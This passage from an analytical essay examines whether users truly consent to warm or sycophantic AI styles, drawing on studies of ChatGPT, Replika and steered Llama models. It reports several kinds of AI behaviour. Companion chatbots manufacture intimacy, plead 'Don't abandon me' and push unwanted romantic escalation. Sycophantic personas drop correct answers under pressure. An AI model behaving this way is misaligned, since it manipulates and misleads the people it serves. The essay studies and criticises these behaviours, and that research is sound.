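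Replika's marketing goes further by advertising a companion that is "Always on your side", according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. That promise appeals to someone who feels alone, but it also describes a friend who will never tell you that you are wrong. People might find it less appealing if the company put it that way.

Still, a label like "Friendly" has to be short, and nobody expects it to list all the effects of the style. A flattering label misleads people only when it leaves out something they would want to know before choosing. For a warm style, that could include whether the AI agrees with them more often.

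### What comes before the choice

The order of screens affects how much a person has put into a product before she makes a decision. All five apps in the audit by Rauh and colleagues disclosed that a feature cost money only after the user had taken steps to use it. Paradot, for example, told the user that it was creating memories. When she grew curious and clicked to see these memories about herself, it showed her a pitch to upgrade.

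Replika's sequence may have a similar effect on the choice of role. A user who opens the relationship menu after naming her companion and picking its face is deciding whether to stay "just friends" with that character, rather than comparing four kinds of software. She might have chosen differently if the app had asked about roles first, but nobody seems to have tested this.

When a user asks for a certain tone during a conversation, ChatGPT can offer to update her settings, so she doesn't have to find them in the menus. The change then applies to all her chats. If Ana asks for a gentler answer after a bad day at work and accepts the offer, what she wanted that evening becomes a standing instruction that also applies when she asks the AI to check her tax return.

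Replika's survey raises a different worry because it asks for personal disclosures before the relationship has begun. A doctor also asks personal questions first, because she can't recommend a treatment without knowing what is wrong, but she has a duty to use the answers for the patient's benefit. A company that learns at sign-up that someone is lonely could use this to support her, or to judge which subscription offer she would find hardest to refuse. Rauh and colleagues recorded the survey but did not establish what Replika does with the answers.

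Disclosure can also create closeness by itself. Between people, intimacy grows when one person reveals something vulnerable and the other accepts it. Onboarding follows roughly the same sequence when a user answers a survey about her desires and mental health and a friendly character then welcomes her. She may therefore feel some attachment to the companion before she has decided what kind she wants.

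### Relationship-based deceptive patterns

Once the conversation starts, the AI can steer the user directly. *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns* (Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) names one way to do this. A deceptive pattern, or dark pattern, is a design that tricks or pressures people into acting against their own interests, such as a countdown timer that hurries them into a purchase. A relationship-based one exploits "the human impulse to build and tend relationships" to get the user to serve the product's interests instead of her own.

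They describe seven types, from baiting users into arguments to isolating them from other people. One is manufacturing intimacy. Some chatbots treat a mundane remark as a brave confession, then tell the user they are glad she trusted them. This imitates both steps of human intimacy without requiring her to reveal anything. In another example, a woman who used Claude for everyday tasks asked it for an essay, and it added an acknowledgments section thanking "my human romantic partner". She took this as a confession of love and asked about their relationship status, and she and Claude began a romance.

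Another type is soliciting care, in which a chatbot asks the user to look after it. One person's companion would say "Don't abandon me" in the middle of a cheerful conversation. The user disliked this and could replace the line by pressing a button to generate a new reply, but felt bad about using it because it seemed like erasing what the companion had said. A provider can cite such a style control as evidence that users are in charge, but the companion's own behaviour makes it harder to use.

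Hiniker and colleagues drew their examples from interviews and chat logs of people in AI romances, the ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, and a researcher's own test conversations with characters on Character.AI. They present the seven types as a starting list and don't estimate how common each one is. The essay example also doesn't fit their definition well, because it is hard to see what Anthropic, which makes Claude, would gain from a stray romantic line in an essay. The line may have been just an odd output. Hiniker and colleagues allow that such patterns could emerge by accident from training that optimises for revenue, but then telling a deceptive pattern from a mistake requires evidence about the training.

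Some evidence suggests that AI companions push for more closeness than users ask for. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a diary and interview study of 16 young adults who had dated an AI, found that the companions were quick to escalate the relationship status, and some insisted on sexual intimacy that users did not always want. For these users, the status they started with did not limit what the companion would try. The study can't show how typical this is, because the sample was small and a few participants had posted publicly about their relationships.

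### Users' approval as a guide to the default

Two experiments suggest that users' ratings of an AI depend a good deal on whether it agrees with them, so high ratings may be a weak defense of a provider's default. Neither ChatGPT's style menu nor Replika's role menu lets users directly set how much the AI agrees with them.

Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, had 1,000 people in the UK chat with a version of GPT-5 about a contested topic, such as higher taxes for the rich or experiments on animals. They first measured each person's opinion and how extroverted they were, then randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against the proposal and to behave like an extrovert or an introvert. After three to five minutes, participants rated the AI on five-point scales.

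In an experiment by Eder and colleagues, people rated an AI as more competent, trustworthy, warm and persuasive when it shared their opinion, and were more satisfied with it. Matching the AI's personality to theirs had little effect and, if anything, tended to lower ratings, since introverts trusted the introverted AI less than extroverts did. In an analysis of trust that included both kinds of match, the standardised effect was a modest 0.22 for opinion and −0.07 for personality. Each person met only one AI, so we can't infer from these ratings which assistant people would pick from a menu.

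Participants rated the AI that agreed with them as more persuasive, but the one that disagreed with them changed their opinions more. Extroverts and introverts rated the extroverted AI about equally, which Eder and colleagues point out may be because people have grown used to extroverted assistants. If so, a provider that surveys its users to find the best default will partly be measuring how familiar they are with the previous default.

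The second experiment compared an AI's reliability with how much people liked it. For *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model, GPT-5.4-mini, four personas. The "objective" persona had instructions to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful. Two sycophantic personas, soft and hard, had instructions to validate the user to different degrees. The baseline had no persona instructions.

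The baseline model and the three personas all scored between 53% and 54% on ordinary knowledge questions. When a simulated user kept pressing them to accept a wrong answer, the objective persona ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6%, the soft sycophant 44.7% and the hard sycophant 8.7%. So the model was fairly easy to sway even when nobody had asked it to be agreeable.

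Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, each with one of the personas. On a five-point scale, the objective persona averaged 3.66 for respect, against 4.47 for the hard sycophant. It averaged 3.76 for satisfaction, against 4.41 for the baseline, and 3.73 for trust, against the baseline's 4.26. The sycophantic personas did no better than the baseline, perhaps because the baseline was already agreeable enough. In a separate study, 198 people used the personas for feedback on their emails, and the finished emails did not differ detectably in quality.

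A company that chose its default by these ratings would reject the most reliable persona. The ratings don't show that people prefer to hear falsehoods, because Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in different tasks. Their instructions also changed the AI's tone along with its willingness to disagree, so participants may have disliked only the objective persona's tone. They did not test a persona that was both warm and firm, which might have done well. GPT-5.4-mini without instructions also differs from ChatGPT's Default. Still, the results suggest that a user who leaves every setting alone can get an AI that gives way when she is wrong, without anyone having asked whether she wants that.

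### Every menu has some default

Somebody has to decide which style comes first, what to call each one and what happens if the user does nothing. If this kind of steering voided consent, nobody could consent by choosing from a list, including patients who pick from the options a surgeon describes. So Ana's choice isn't defective merely because a provider steered her.

This is a good objection to treating all steering alike, but providers can avoid more steering than it suggests. OpenAI needs a name for its standard style, but it doesn't have to describe that style as neutral. Replika has to ask its questions in some order, but it could let people choose a role before asking about their mental health. A provider could even drop the default and make every new user choose. That might be worse than a well-chosen default, since people who have never used the styles would mostly be guessing.

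Whether framing is acceptable depends mainly on why the provider chose it. A useful test is whether the provider would keep the arrangement if it stopped earning anything from it. It would probably keep a default that most newcomers find easy to use. Rauh and colleagues found an app that started people on a paid chat model when free ones were available, and the provider would not keep that default. It presumably would not keep a Replika feature described by eSafety either, in which the companion's mood depends partly on how many gifts the user buys for it in the app.

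A warm default is harder to judge. OpenAI says it made GPT-5.1 warmer because users wanted an AI that was enjoyable to talk to, and this may well be true. Warmth might also keep people subscribed, and outsiders can't easily tell which motive led to the decision because both would lead to the same setting. Rauh and colleagues avoid the question by counting a design as a dark pattern if it benefits the designer at the user's expense, regardless of intent. Even so, their annotators disagreed about 8 of the 100 cases they recorded involving how the apps present choices, mostly over when an ordinary sales or engagement technique becomes manipulative.

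Framing a choice in the provider's interest does not automatically invalidate consent either. Like the passer-by with the flower in Mandava and Millum's example, Ana may have validly agreed to a friendly tone even if the provider wronged her by nudging her towards it for profit.

Steering weakens the claim that users' choices show what they want. Suppose that 50 of 100 newcomers would end up with the friendly style if the provider preselected the plain one. The average default effect predicts that 77 would if it preselected the friendly one. Then at least 27 of the 77 have the friendly style only because of the preselection, and the provider can't tell which 27. If it chose that default to gain them, it can hardly cite all 77 as proof of demand. Any of the 77 who never opened the menu made no choice, so they gave no consent for the steering to invalidate.

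Ana did open the menu. If the provider had preselected the plain style, she overrode the default, and her tap is good evidence that she wanted a friendlier AI than the one she had been given. It is much weaker evidence of how much friendlier she wanted the AI to be, or whether she also wanted it to agree with her more.

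## How conversations with an AI change what people choose next

Once Ana has picked the friendly style, her conversations with the AI can affect what she picks next. Researchers call this path dependence, where earlier choices or experiences make some later choices more likely. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, compare it to confiding in a colleague. Someone who mentions a personal problem at work and gets a warm reply will probably go back to that colleague next time, and may gradually stop confiding in other people.

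Shi et al. think this effect is stronger with an AI than with a colleague. A good conversation raises people's opinion of how well an AI can support them. An AI is also available at any hour, so going back to friends, who may be busy or asleep, seems harder. Most of the evidence concerns whether people would rather confide in an AI or a human, which isn't quite Ana's question, but one experiment let people choose between AI styles.

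### Five minutes with an AI or a stranger

The same four researchers, joined by Guy Laban, tested path dependence in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. They recruited about 1,700 people for two experiments. Each person recalled a recent emotional experience, rated what it would be like to share it with an AI and with a human stranger, and said which they would prefer. The researchers then assigned partners at random, so only some people got the one they preferred.

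Participants chatted by text for five minutes with either an AI or another participant, and they knew which. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. Both kinds of partner had the same instructions to be supportive and empathetic. Afterward, participants chose between an AI and a human stranger for the next time they had something emotional to share.

Of the people who had talked to an AI, 70.1% chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The difference appeared whether people had originally wanted an AI or a human.

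The researchers conclude that talking to an AI made people more willing to choose one again. This holds relative to talking to a stranger, but people's first choices suggest that the difference came mostly from people becoming less willing to choose an AI after talking to a stranger. Before the conversations, 358 of the 529 people in the AI group (67.7%) wanted an AI, and that share rose by only about 2 percentage points afterward. In the human group, 258 of 415 (62.2%) wanted an AI, and the share fell by about 17 points. These are rough estimates, because the wording of the question changed slightly and no group answered it twice without a conversation in between. Still, the main effect may have been that people who expected to dislike talking to a stranger found it better than they had feared.

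People's ratings of their partners fit this reading. Before the conversation, people expected a human to be more judgmental than an AI. Those who then talked to a human stranger rated their partner 1.23 points less judgmental, on a seven-point scale, than they had expected. They did not find the stranger more emotionally supportive than expected, and those who had wanted a human were disappointed by the support they received. People who talked to an AI rated it 1.07 points more emotionally supportive and 0.52 points less judgmental than they had expected.

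The paper's title refers to another result, that people who had wanted an AI and got one rated the conversation as more empathetic, enjoyable and satisfying than people who talked to a human did. People who had wanted a human but got an AI mostly did not give higher ratings than people who talked to a human, although the pooled data from the two experiments showed that they were somewhat more satisfied. Yet a language model's ratings of the AI's replies showed no difference in empathy between replies to people who had wanted an AI and replies to those who had not.

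The researchers randomised only the partner and not the first choice, so the results could mean that choosing an AI makes its replies feel better, or just that people who like talking to AIs tend to choose them. In either case, good reviews from people who picked the friendly style give a provider a poor guide to how everyone else would find it.

Two features of these experiments limit what they show about everyday life. People chose again right after the conversation, and the human option was a stranger. Most people deciding whether to confide in an AI could talk to a friend, partner or relative instead.

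### A month of daily conversations

The same paper reports a longer study, run with OpenAI, that partly avoids both problems. The researchers analysed 981 people who used ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) gives examples of the daily prompts. People in the personal group might ask for help reflecting on what they were most grateful for, while those in the non-personal group might discuss whether remote work makes companies more productive. The open-ended group could discuss anything.

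On the first and last days, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. They could choose a chatbot, a human or both, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Conversations | Chose an AI, day 1 | Chose an AI, day 28 | Chose a human, day 1 | Chose a human, day 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
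| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |
| All participants | 25.4% | 31.9% | 82.1% | 76.5% |

Most people in every group still chose a human at the end. At least 15% of the personal group must have ticked both human and AI on day 28, so some who added the AI also kept choosing a human. But preference for a human fell by 10.3 points in that group, significantly more than in the non-personal group. The fall in the open-ended group did not differ significantly from the non-personal group's.

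The study had no group that went without AI. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, an earlier report on the same trial, that holidays or the season could therefore explain why participants became less lonely and socialised less over the month. The time of year could also explain the overall rise in preference for AI, but it explains the differences between topics less convincingly because it should have affected all three groups. Preference for AI rose about 13 points more in the personal group than in the non-personal one, and the topic of conversation is the most likely reason.

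A more serious problem is that fewer than two in five of the 2,539 people who enrolled made it into the analysis. The rest withdrew, skipped surveys, missed daily tasks, hardly used the chatbot or were excluded for other reasons. The results therefore describe people who were willing to talk to a chatbot every day for a month. The groups also differed from the start, with 31.6% of the personal group already choosing an AI on day 1, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. That is a large gap for groups formed at random, and the exclusions may have contributed to it. The researchers adjusted for each person's starting preference, which helps but can't rule out other differences between the groups.

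The study also measured only what people said they would do. Nobody checked whom they actually confided in.

The personal group's month was also unusual, since OpenAI found in a separate analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions that emotional engagement was rare. The open-ended group is closer to ordinary use, and fewer than one in ten of its conversations were mainly about emotional support. Its preference for AI still rose by 9.5 points, so a month of personal conversations doesn't seem necessary to change whom people would turn to.

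How often the AI validated the user's feelings was one of the strongest conversational predictors of people's final preferences. An increase of one standard deviation in validation was associated with about twice the odds of choosing an AI at the end. This correlation may not be causal, because people who were already warming to the AI may have told it more about their feelings, which would have given it more to validate.

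### How an agreeable AI affects other relationships

Researchers have to vary validation themselves to find out what it does. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did this in most of the five studies in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. They instructed GPT-4o to agree with and support the user's views, and compared it with a neutral version of the same model, in which a second step removed any affirming language from the replies. Both versions had the same instructions on tone and format, so the comparison comes close to testing agreeableness, one part of relational style, on its own.

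In the first study, 228 people said what kinds of support they would want when they needed advice. They wanted emotional support and recognition of their strengths much more from someone close to them than from an AI. In the second study, 391 people discussed a personal problem with one of the two AIs. Those who talked to the sycophantic one felt they received more of these two kinds of support, but they did not rate its practical advice and new perspectives any higher.

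In the third study, 592 people named someone they would normally go to for advice, then talked to an AI about their problem. Those who talked to a sycophantic AI expected to need more effort to make that person understand them (d = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26). These effects are small. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had talked to the sycophantic AI would expect to need more effort only about 55% of the time.

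The fourth study followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those with an AI had 12 conversations with it about personal matters, many involving a questionable plan such as ending a friendship. People generally preferred to take personal advice from friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the group with a sycophantic AI than in the group with a neutral one. The sycophantic group also reported slightly less satisfaction with their social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70), even though they spent about as much time with other people.

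Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the AI raised the standard by which people judged their relationships. People in the neutral group rated other humans 0.56 points higher than the AI at understanding them. In the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13 points, and this smaller gap statistically accounted for about two fifths of the difference in satisfaction.

But their social lives may really have got worse. The sycophantic AI gave more self-focused advice, and people were more inclined to act on it. Someone who follows such advice for three weeks might argue more with friends while seeing them just as often. In another study, of 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic AI did not make people blame the other person more for a conflict. This is evidence against one way the advice could do harm, but it doesn't show what happens when people act on the advice for weeks.

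The three-week study included a group without AI, but those people filled in only the first and last surveys. The researchers measured advice preferences and social satisfaction weekly, so they could compare these only between the AI groups. The results show how the effects of an agreeable AI differed from those of a neutral one, but not whether the neutral AI also made people less satisfied than they would have been without AI.

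### Choosing after trying three styles

In the fifth study, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 participants each hold short conversations about a personal problem with a sycophantic AI, a neutral one and one that challenged their views. The AIs were labelled only A, B and C, and their order was random. When asked which AI they would most like to continue talking to, 54.6% of participants chose the sycophantic one.

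Some of the worries about menus don't apply to this result, because participants saw no flattering labels and had no default to stay with. The order of the conversations didn't seem to matter either, since people were no more likely to choose the AI they had tried first. Those who chose the sycophantic AI were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who preferred the challenging AI more often said that its advice was the most objective. People seem to have noticed real differences and chosen according to what they wanted, which for nearly half of them was something other than agreement.

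This choice is better informed than Ana's. But each conversation lasted only three exchanges, and a trial that short can't show people how they would feel about their friends after three weeks.

### Learning, habit and changed values

Economists face a similar puzzle in explaining why shoppers tend to buy the brand they bought last time. *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia* (Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi, 2010) considers three explanations: past purchases changed what shoppers prefer, looking for alternatives takes effort, or shoppers have learned about the product. Ana's answer on day 30 could likewise reflect learning, habit or a change in what she values.

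Learning and changed values are easy to confuse because both can make a person sincerely prefer something new. *Becker’s thesis and three models of preference change* includes a model in which new preferences come entirely from new information, while the person's fundamental desires stay fixed. In the earlier formula for expected value, learning changes P, the probability that an option will turn out a certain way, while a change in values changes V, how much that outcome is worth to the person. Habit can affect what someone chooses without changing P or V.

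Suppose that after a bad day Ana can tell the AI about it or ring a friend. On day 1, ringing the friend is worth 6 to her, after allowing for the effort. She would value comfort from the AI at 10 but thinks she has only a 50% chance of getting it, so telling the AI is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, and she rings the friend. On day 30 she tells the AI instead. Here are three ways that could have come about:

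- She has learned that its replies comfort her 80% of the time, so telling it is now worth 0.8 × 10 = 8.
- She still expects comfort only half the time but now values it at 16, so telling the AI is worth 0.5 × 16 = 8.
- She expects and values the same things as before, but she is so used to opening the app that ringing anyone takes 2 points more effort. Ringing the friend is now worth 4, and telling the AI is still worth 5.

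Someone who saw only her choices could not tell these apart. To do that, researchers need other measurements.

| Explanation | What has changed | What would be evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | What she expects from each option | Her ratings change along with her choice, and change back if later experience disappoints her |
| Habit | How much effort it takes to do something different | The change grows with repetition, and a break weakens it |
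| Changed values | How much she cares about what each option offers | Her expectations stay the same, but she now cares less about, say, whether a human is listening |

Learning explains the five-minute experiments well. People revised their ratings of emotional support and freedom from judgement, the ratings that had best predicted their first choice, and five minutes is too short to form much of a habit. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, the difference in advice preferences appeared early and persisted, as one would expect if people quickly learned what their AI was like.

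The 28-day study provides some evidence against habit as the cause of the change in preference. Fang and colleagues report that the non-personal group spent almost as long with ChatGPT each day as the personal group (4.92 versus 5.12 minutes). If the routine of opening ChatGPT had caused the change, preference for AI should have risen in both groups, but it rose only in the personal group. The personal group's preferences changed most, yet it ended the month with slightly lower emotional dependence than the open-ended group, after adjusting for how long people used the chatbot.

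These results don't rule out habit. Someone could form a habit of telling an AI about her problems, but people who discussed remote work had no chance to form it. The measure of emotional dependence covers distress at being separated from the chatbot, and many habits involve no distress. People were also told to talk every day, so their use doesn't show what they would have done otherwise. And a person can keep wanting conversations that she enjoys less than she used to, but asking her whom she would choose won't reveal this.

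Changes in values are the hardest to detect because people's choices depend on more than how good they think the support is. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) ran four studies in which people chose between a human's and an AI's response to an emotional situation. They chose the human 57% to 62% of the time across the studies, although they rated the AI's responses higher when they did choose them. The fourth study used situations from the participants' own lives, with much the same result. This may be because many people care whether a human is replying, as well as how comforting the words are. They may also be wary of AI in general.

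If a month with an AI made someone care less about this, her values would have changed even if she had learned nothing new about AI. None of these studies tested directly for such a change. In the five-minute experiments, the researchers asked people how important support, advice, confidentiality and freedom from judgement were to them, but only before the conversation. They could have looked for a change in values simply by asking again afterwards. They could also have asked how much it mattered to people that a human was listening.

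The lower social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found is the closest thing to evidence of changed values. If people's relationships stayed the same, people had started judging them by a higher standard. But the agreeable AI's advice may have harmed those relationships, in which case people were correctly reporting that their relationships had got worse.

### Which explanations strengthen consent

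If Ana's second yes reflects learning, she is judging by the same values as before, but with better information. If she had believed on day 1 that the friendly style helps on bad evenings and rarely wastes her time, she would have wanted it then for the same reasons.

Ana's yes gives no such support if it came from habit, because she might have said yes to any style she had used for a month. A provider could test for this by giving half its new users the friendly style and half the plain one, then asking everyone whether they want to keep the style they have. If 90% of each group said yes, the provider could not cite the friendly group's answers as evidence that people prefer friendliness.

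If the month changed her values, her preference is endogenous, meaning that the conversations helped shape it, even if it is sincere and well informed. In that case, she would not have endorsed it on day 1, even with full information. Whether this weakens her consent depends on how the change happened, and philosophers disagree about how to test that.

What Ana learns makes her choice better informed only if it is true. The people who expected more effort from a confidant after talking to a sycophantic AI had learned nothing new about that person. If Ana stops ringing her sister because she now expects it to be hard work, she is acting on a belief she has no evidence for. Her choice would be less informed than it was on day 1, though she would think she had learned from experience.

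Ana also learns only about the option she uses. In the five-minute experiments, people assigned to a stranger found that strangers were less judgmental than they had feared. Many of them had asked for an AI, and would have kept that fear if the researchers had given them one. Outside an experiment, people choose whom they talk to, so someone who turns to an AI because she fears judgment may never discover that her fear was exaggerated. Each good conversation with the AI gives her another reason not to try talking to a stranger.

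Some effects are too small for a person to notice from her own experience. Ana could not tell that her satisfaction with her friends was 0.19 points lower than it would have been with a neutral AI, but a provider with millions of users could measure the difference. Shi and colleagues want the law to require AI platforms to tell people at sign-up that using the AI may reduce their preference for human connection. Ana would need the provider to tell her this however long she had used the friendly style.

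## Habituation, attachment and the difficulty of changing one's mind

A month with the friendly style can also change how much Ana enjoys it and how hard she would find it to give up. She might enjoy the AI's warmth a little less each week but be sadder to lose it. In that case, the fact that she keeps using the style is weak evidence that she approves of it.

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something through repeated exposure. The standard definition, which *Habituation to pain* quotes, excludes cases where the senses or muscles are tired. Someone who no longer notices a ticking clock can still hear it. According to *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness*, the response recovers at least partly after a break. This complicates testing Ana's preference with a weekend on the plain style. The friendly style may please her more on Monday than it did on Friday just because she has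 had a rest from it.

### Liking and wanting

People can also want something more without enjoying it more. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in key parts of their brains. The rats still liked sugar but no longer wanted it. They never ate or drank on their own, but they licked their lips as usual when experimenters put a sweet solution in their mouths.

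Addiction can increase wanting without increasing liking. Robinson and Berridge argue that repeated drug use makes some people's brains more reactive to cues such as the sight of the drug, so they want it more while their pleasure in it stays level or falls. In a ten-year study they cite, people who developed a drinking disorder came to want alcohol more but liked it about as much as before. Robinson and Berridge distinguish this wanting from the distress of withdrawal, because people often relapse months after withdrawal has ended. It also differs from a considered desire, since a person can feel it while sincerely trying to quit.

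They developed the theory for drugs, though they now think something similar happens in some compulsive gamblers and binge eaters. Most people who try heroin don't become addicted, so exposure alone isn't enough. Nobody has shown that chatbots change the brain in this way. Still, as with drugs, going back to an AI again and again doesn't prove that a person enjoys it, let alone that she thinks it is good for her.

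### Four weeks with a steered AI

The most direct evidence about liking and wanting an AI comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. In spring 2025, Hannah Rose Kirk and her colleagues ran two randomised trials with UK adults. In one, 2,028 people signed up to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and about nine in ten finished. In the other, 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions about a month later.

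Each person got one of five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, ranging from cold and formal to very relationship-seeking. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either their own lives and feelings or UK policy, and gave half of them an AI that remembered earlier conversations.

The researchers made the five versions by steering the model. A language model converts a conversation into long lists of numbers and computes its reply from them. The researchers trained another such list, called a steering vector, on about 16,000 pairs of replies. One reply in each pair was relationship-seeking, with features such as humour, displayed emotion, claims of lived experience or interest in the user, and the other was relationship-avoiding. Adding the vector to the model's own numbers made relationship-seeking replies more likely, and subtracting it made them less likely. For the five versions,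 the researchers multiplied the vector by −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 or +1 before adding it, where 0 leaves the model unchanged.

A written instruction to be friendly would have been simpler, but users can override an instruction by asking for a different manner. When simulated users made requests such as "act more like a tool", instructed models shifted by about 4 points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking. The steered model shifted by less than 0.25 points, even at stronger settings than those used in the trials. So participants couldn't easily change the style they had been given.

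As a side effect, steering also changed how sycophantic the model was. In separate tests, its sycophancy score rose from 36.9% at a setting of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5. People with the warmer versions therefore probably got more agreement as well as more warmth, and the trials can't separate the effects of the two.

Participants gave most of their ratings on scales from 0 to 100. The table compares the two relationship-seeking versions with the two relationship-avoiding ones in the four-week trial.

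| What people rated | Average difference, in points | Over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 | The difference shrank from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2, no reliable difference | Little change in the difference |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 | Fell in general, and faster with relationship-seeking AI |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose in general, and faster with relationship-seeking AI |
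| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 | No clear change after the first week |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Asked only at the start and end |

Habituation explains only about half of the change in engagement. As people tired of the relationship-seeking AI, their ratings of it fell by 0.17 points a session, or roughly 3 points between the first session and the twentieth. But their ratings of the colder AI also rose by 0.19 points a session, or between 3 and 4 points in total. If Ana is like them, she probably underrated the plain style on day 1, and she won't discover this as long as she uses the friendly one.

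The sadness rose mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access to the AI. People with relationship-seeking AI were sadder than the others. The end of a paid routine may have saddened some people whichever AI they had, but it can't explain this difference because everyone faced it.

The researchers also looked for attachment in participants' behavior. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye to their AI, which took extra time for no extra pay. 44% did. Warmth alone didn't explain this, because the coldest version also drew many goodbyes. Of the people who said goodbye to that version, 15.8% felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with no more than 3.5% for any other version.

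Most of the effects were largest at +0.5. At +1 the AI put some people off, perhaps because it showed too much emotion for a machine. A user therefore can't protect herself just by avoiding the most effusive style.

Keeping an ordinary default may not protect her from the effects either. The researchers had GPT-4.1 score replies from 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking, on a scale from 1 to 10. Scores rose by about 0.95 points a year, and the median 2025 model matched a steering setting of 0.28, more than halfway from the unsteered model to the setting with the largest effects. These scores depend on a single AI judge and don't cover models released in 2026.

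People felt slightly better right after talking to the warmer AI than after talking to the colder one, but this benefit shrank over the month. By the end, the warmer AI had made no measurable difference to emotional or social health. People who had discussed their feelings finished with very slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed policy (by 0.06 standard deviations).

### Wanting more and liking less

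These averages could hide very different experiences, so the researchers also worked out a trend for each person. They measured liking by how likeable and engaging people rated the AI, and wanting by how sad they were each week that the conversations were over.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

Most commonly, people came to like the AI more and want it more, which looks healthy. But nearly a quarter came to want it more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a sign of developing dependency.

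Compared with relationship-avoiding AI, relationship-seeking AI led one extra person in every 23 to want the AI more while liking it less. The reported odds ratio of 1.28 implies that this pattern appeared in roughly 21% of people with relationship-avoiding AI and 25% of those with relationship-seeking AI. The difference is about 4.3 percentage points before rounding, or one in 23. Among people who discussed their feelings with relationship-seeking AI, there was one extra case in every 11, relative to those who discussed policy with relationship-avoiding AI.

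The 23.0% includes anyone whose liking trended down while their sadness trended up, even if both changes were slight, so it is not the share of people who became dependent. Sadness that conversations are over is also closer to withdrawal distress than to wanting in Robinson and Berridge's sense, and the trial didn't show that anyone felt a compulsion to go back to the AI. For consent, though, the sadness may matter more than any craving, because a user would have to go through it to leave.

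The trial also differs from Ana's situation because the researchers assigned each person a style. Someone who chose a warm AI might tire of it more slowly because it suits her, or become attached to it faster. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* gives some reason to expect a difference, since people enjoyed talking to an AI more if they had wanted one. The researchers also paid participants to keep talking, so the trial can't show who would have stopped without payment.

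The evidence that repeated use matters is weaker than the evidence about style. After one session, an AI's relationship-seeking made no reliable difference to whether people expected to seek AI companionship a month later, whereas after four weeks of sessions it did. People in the longer trial were also about twice as likely to say goodbye. But participants weren't randomly assigned to one session or a month, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. People willing to sign up for four weeks may, for example, be more likely to grow attached.

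### How often attachment becomes hard to stop

Other studies suggest that people who become attached to an AI do not usually find it hard to stop using it. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day randomised trial of 183 people, in which some chatted daily with an AI companion and others played word games. At a follow-up four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming.

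Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, followed up 114 adults from a five-week experiment. During the experiment, people who used AI daily for social and emotional purposes grew more attached to it but didn't report becoming more dependent. A year later, Suh and colleagues asked about problematic use, meaning use that is hard to regulate and interferes with the rest of a person's life. People who had earlier reported stronger motives for using AI, including practical ones, tended to report more problematic use. The link had more to do with whether they used AI to manage their feelings than with how often they used it.

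This fits the accounts of people who started using an AI for job applications and drifted into romance with it, but it doesn't show that emotional use caused the problems. Someone whose life is already getting harder may turn to an AI for comfort and lose control of how much she uses it. The problem score also leaves out whether people had tried and failed to cut down, which is the question closest to withdrawing consent, because the researchers thought it overlapped with another measure in their survey.

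Many people do stop using chatbots. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. About a year later, 439 of them answered a second survey, and 108 of those no longer used chatbots at all. Nearly two thirds of the original group didn't answer again, so the true share could be quite different. The figure also doesn't show how hard it was to stop.

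### What continued use can show

Suppose the provider never asks Ana its question on day 30. It might still argue that she has agreed to the style by carrying on, since she could have changed it at any time. This argument holds only if people who disapprove of the style leave.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 50 of 100 users approve of the friendly style on reflection and 50 don't. Of the 50 who approve, 48 keep it. If leaving is easy, perhaps only 15 of the others keep it too, so 48 of the 63 who remain approve of it (76%). If leaving is hard and 40 of the others stay, 48 of the 88 who remain approve (55%). The second figure is barely above the 50% the provider could have assumed without usage data. Yet because more users stayed, the provider appears to have stronger evidence of demand.

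The trial suggests why some people who disapprove might stay. A user can enjoy the AI less and feel less understood by it, yet be sadder at the thought of losing it. Habit and defaults could also keep her there. Even if the provider correctly guessed that she approves, her approval would not amount to consent.

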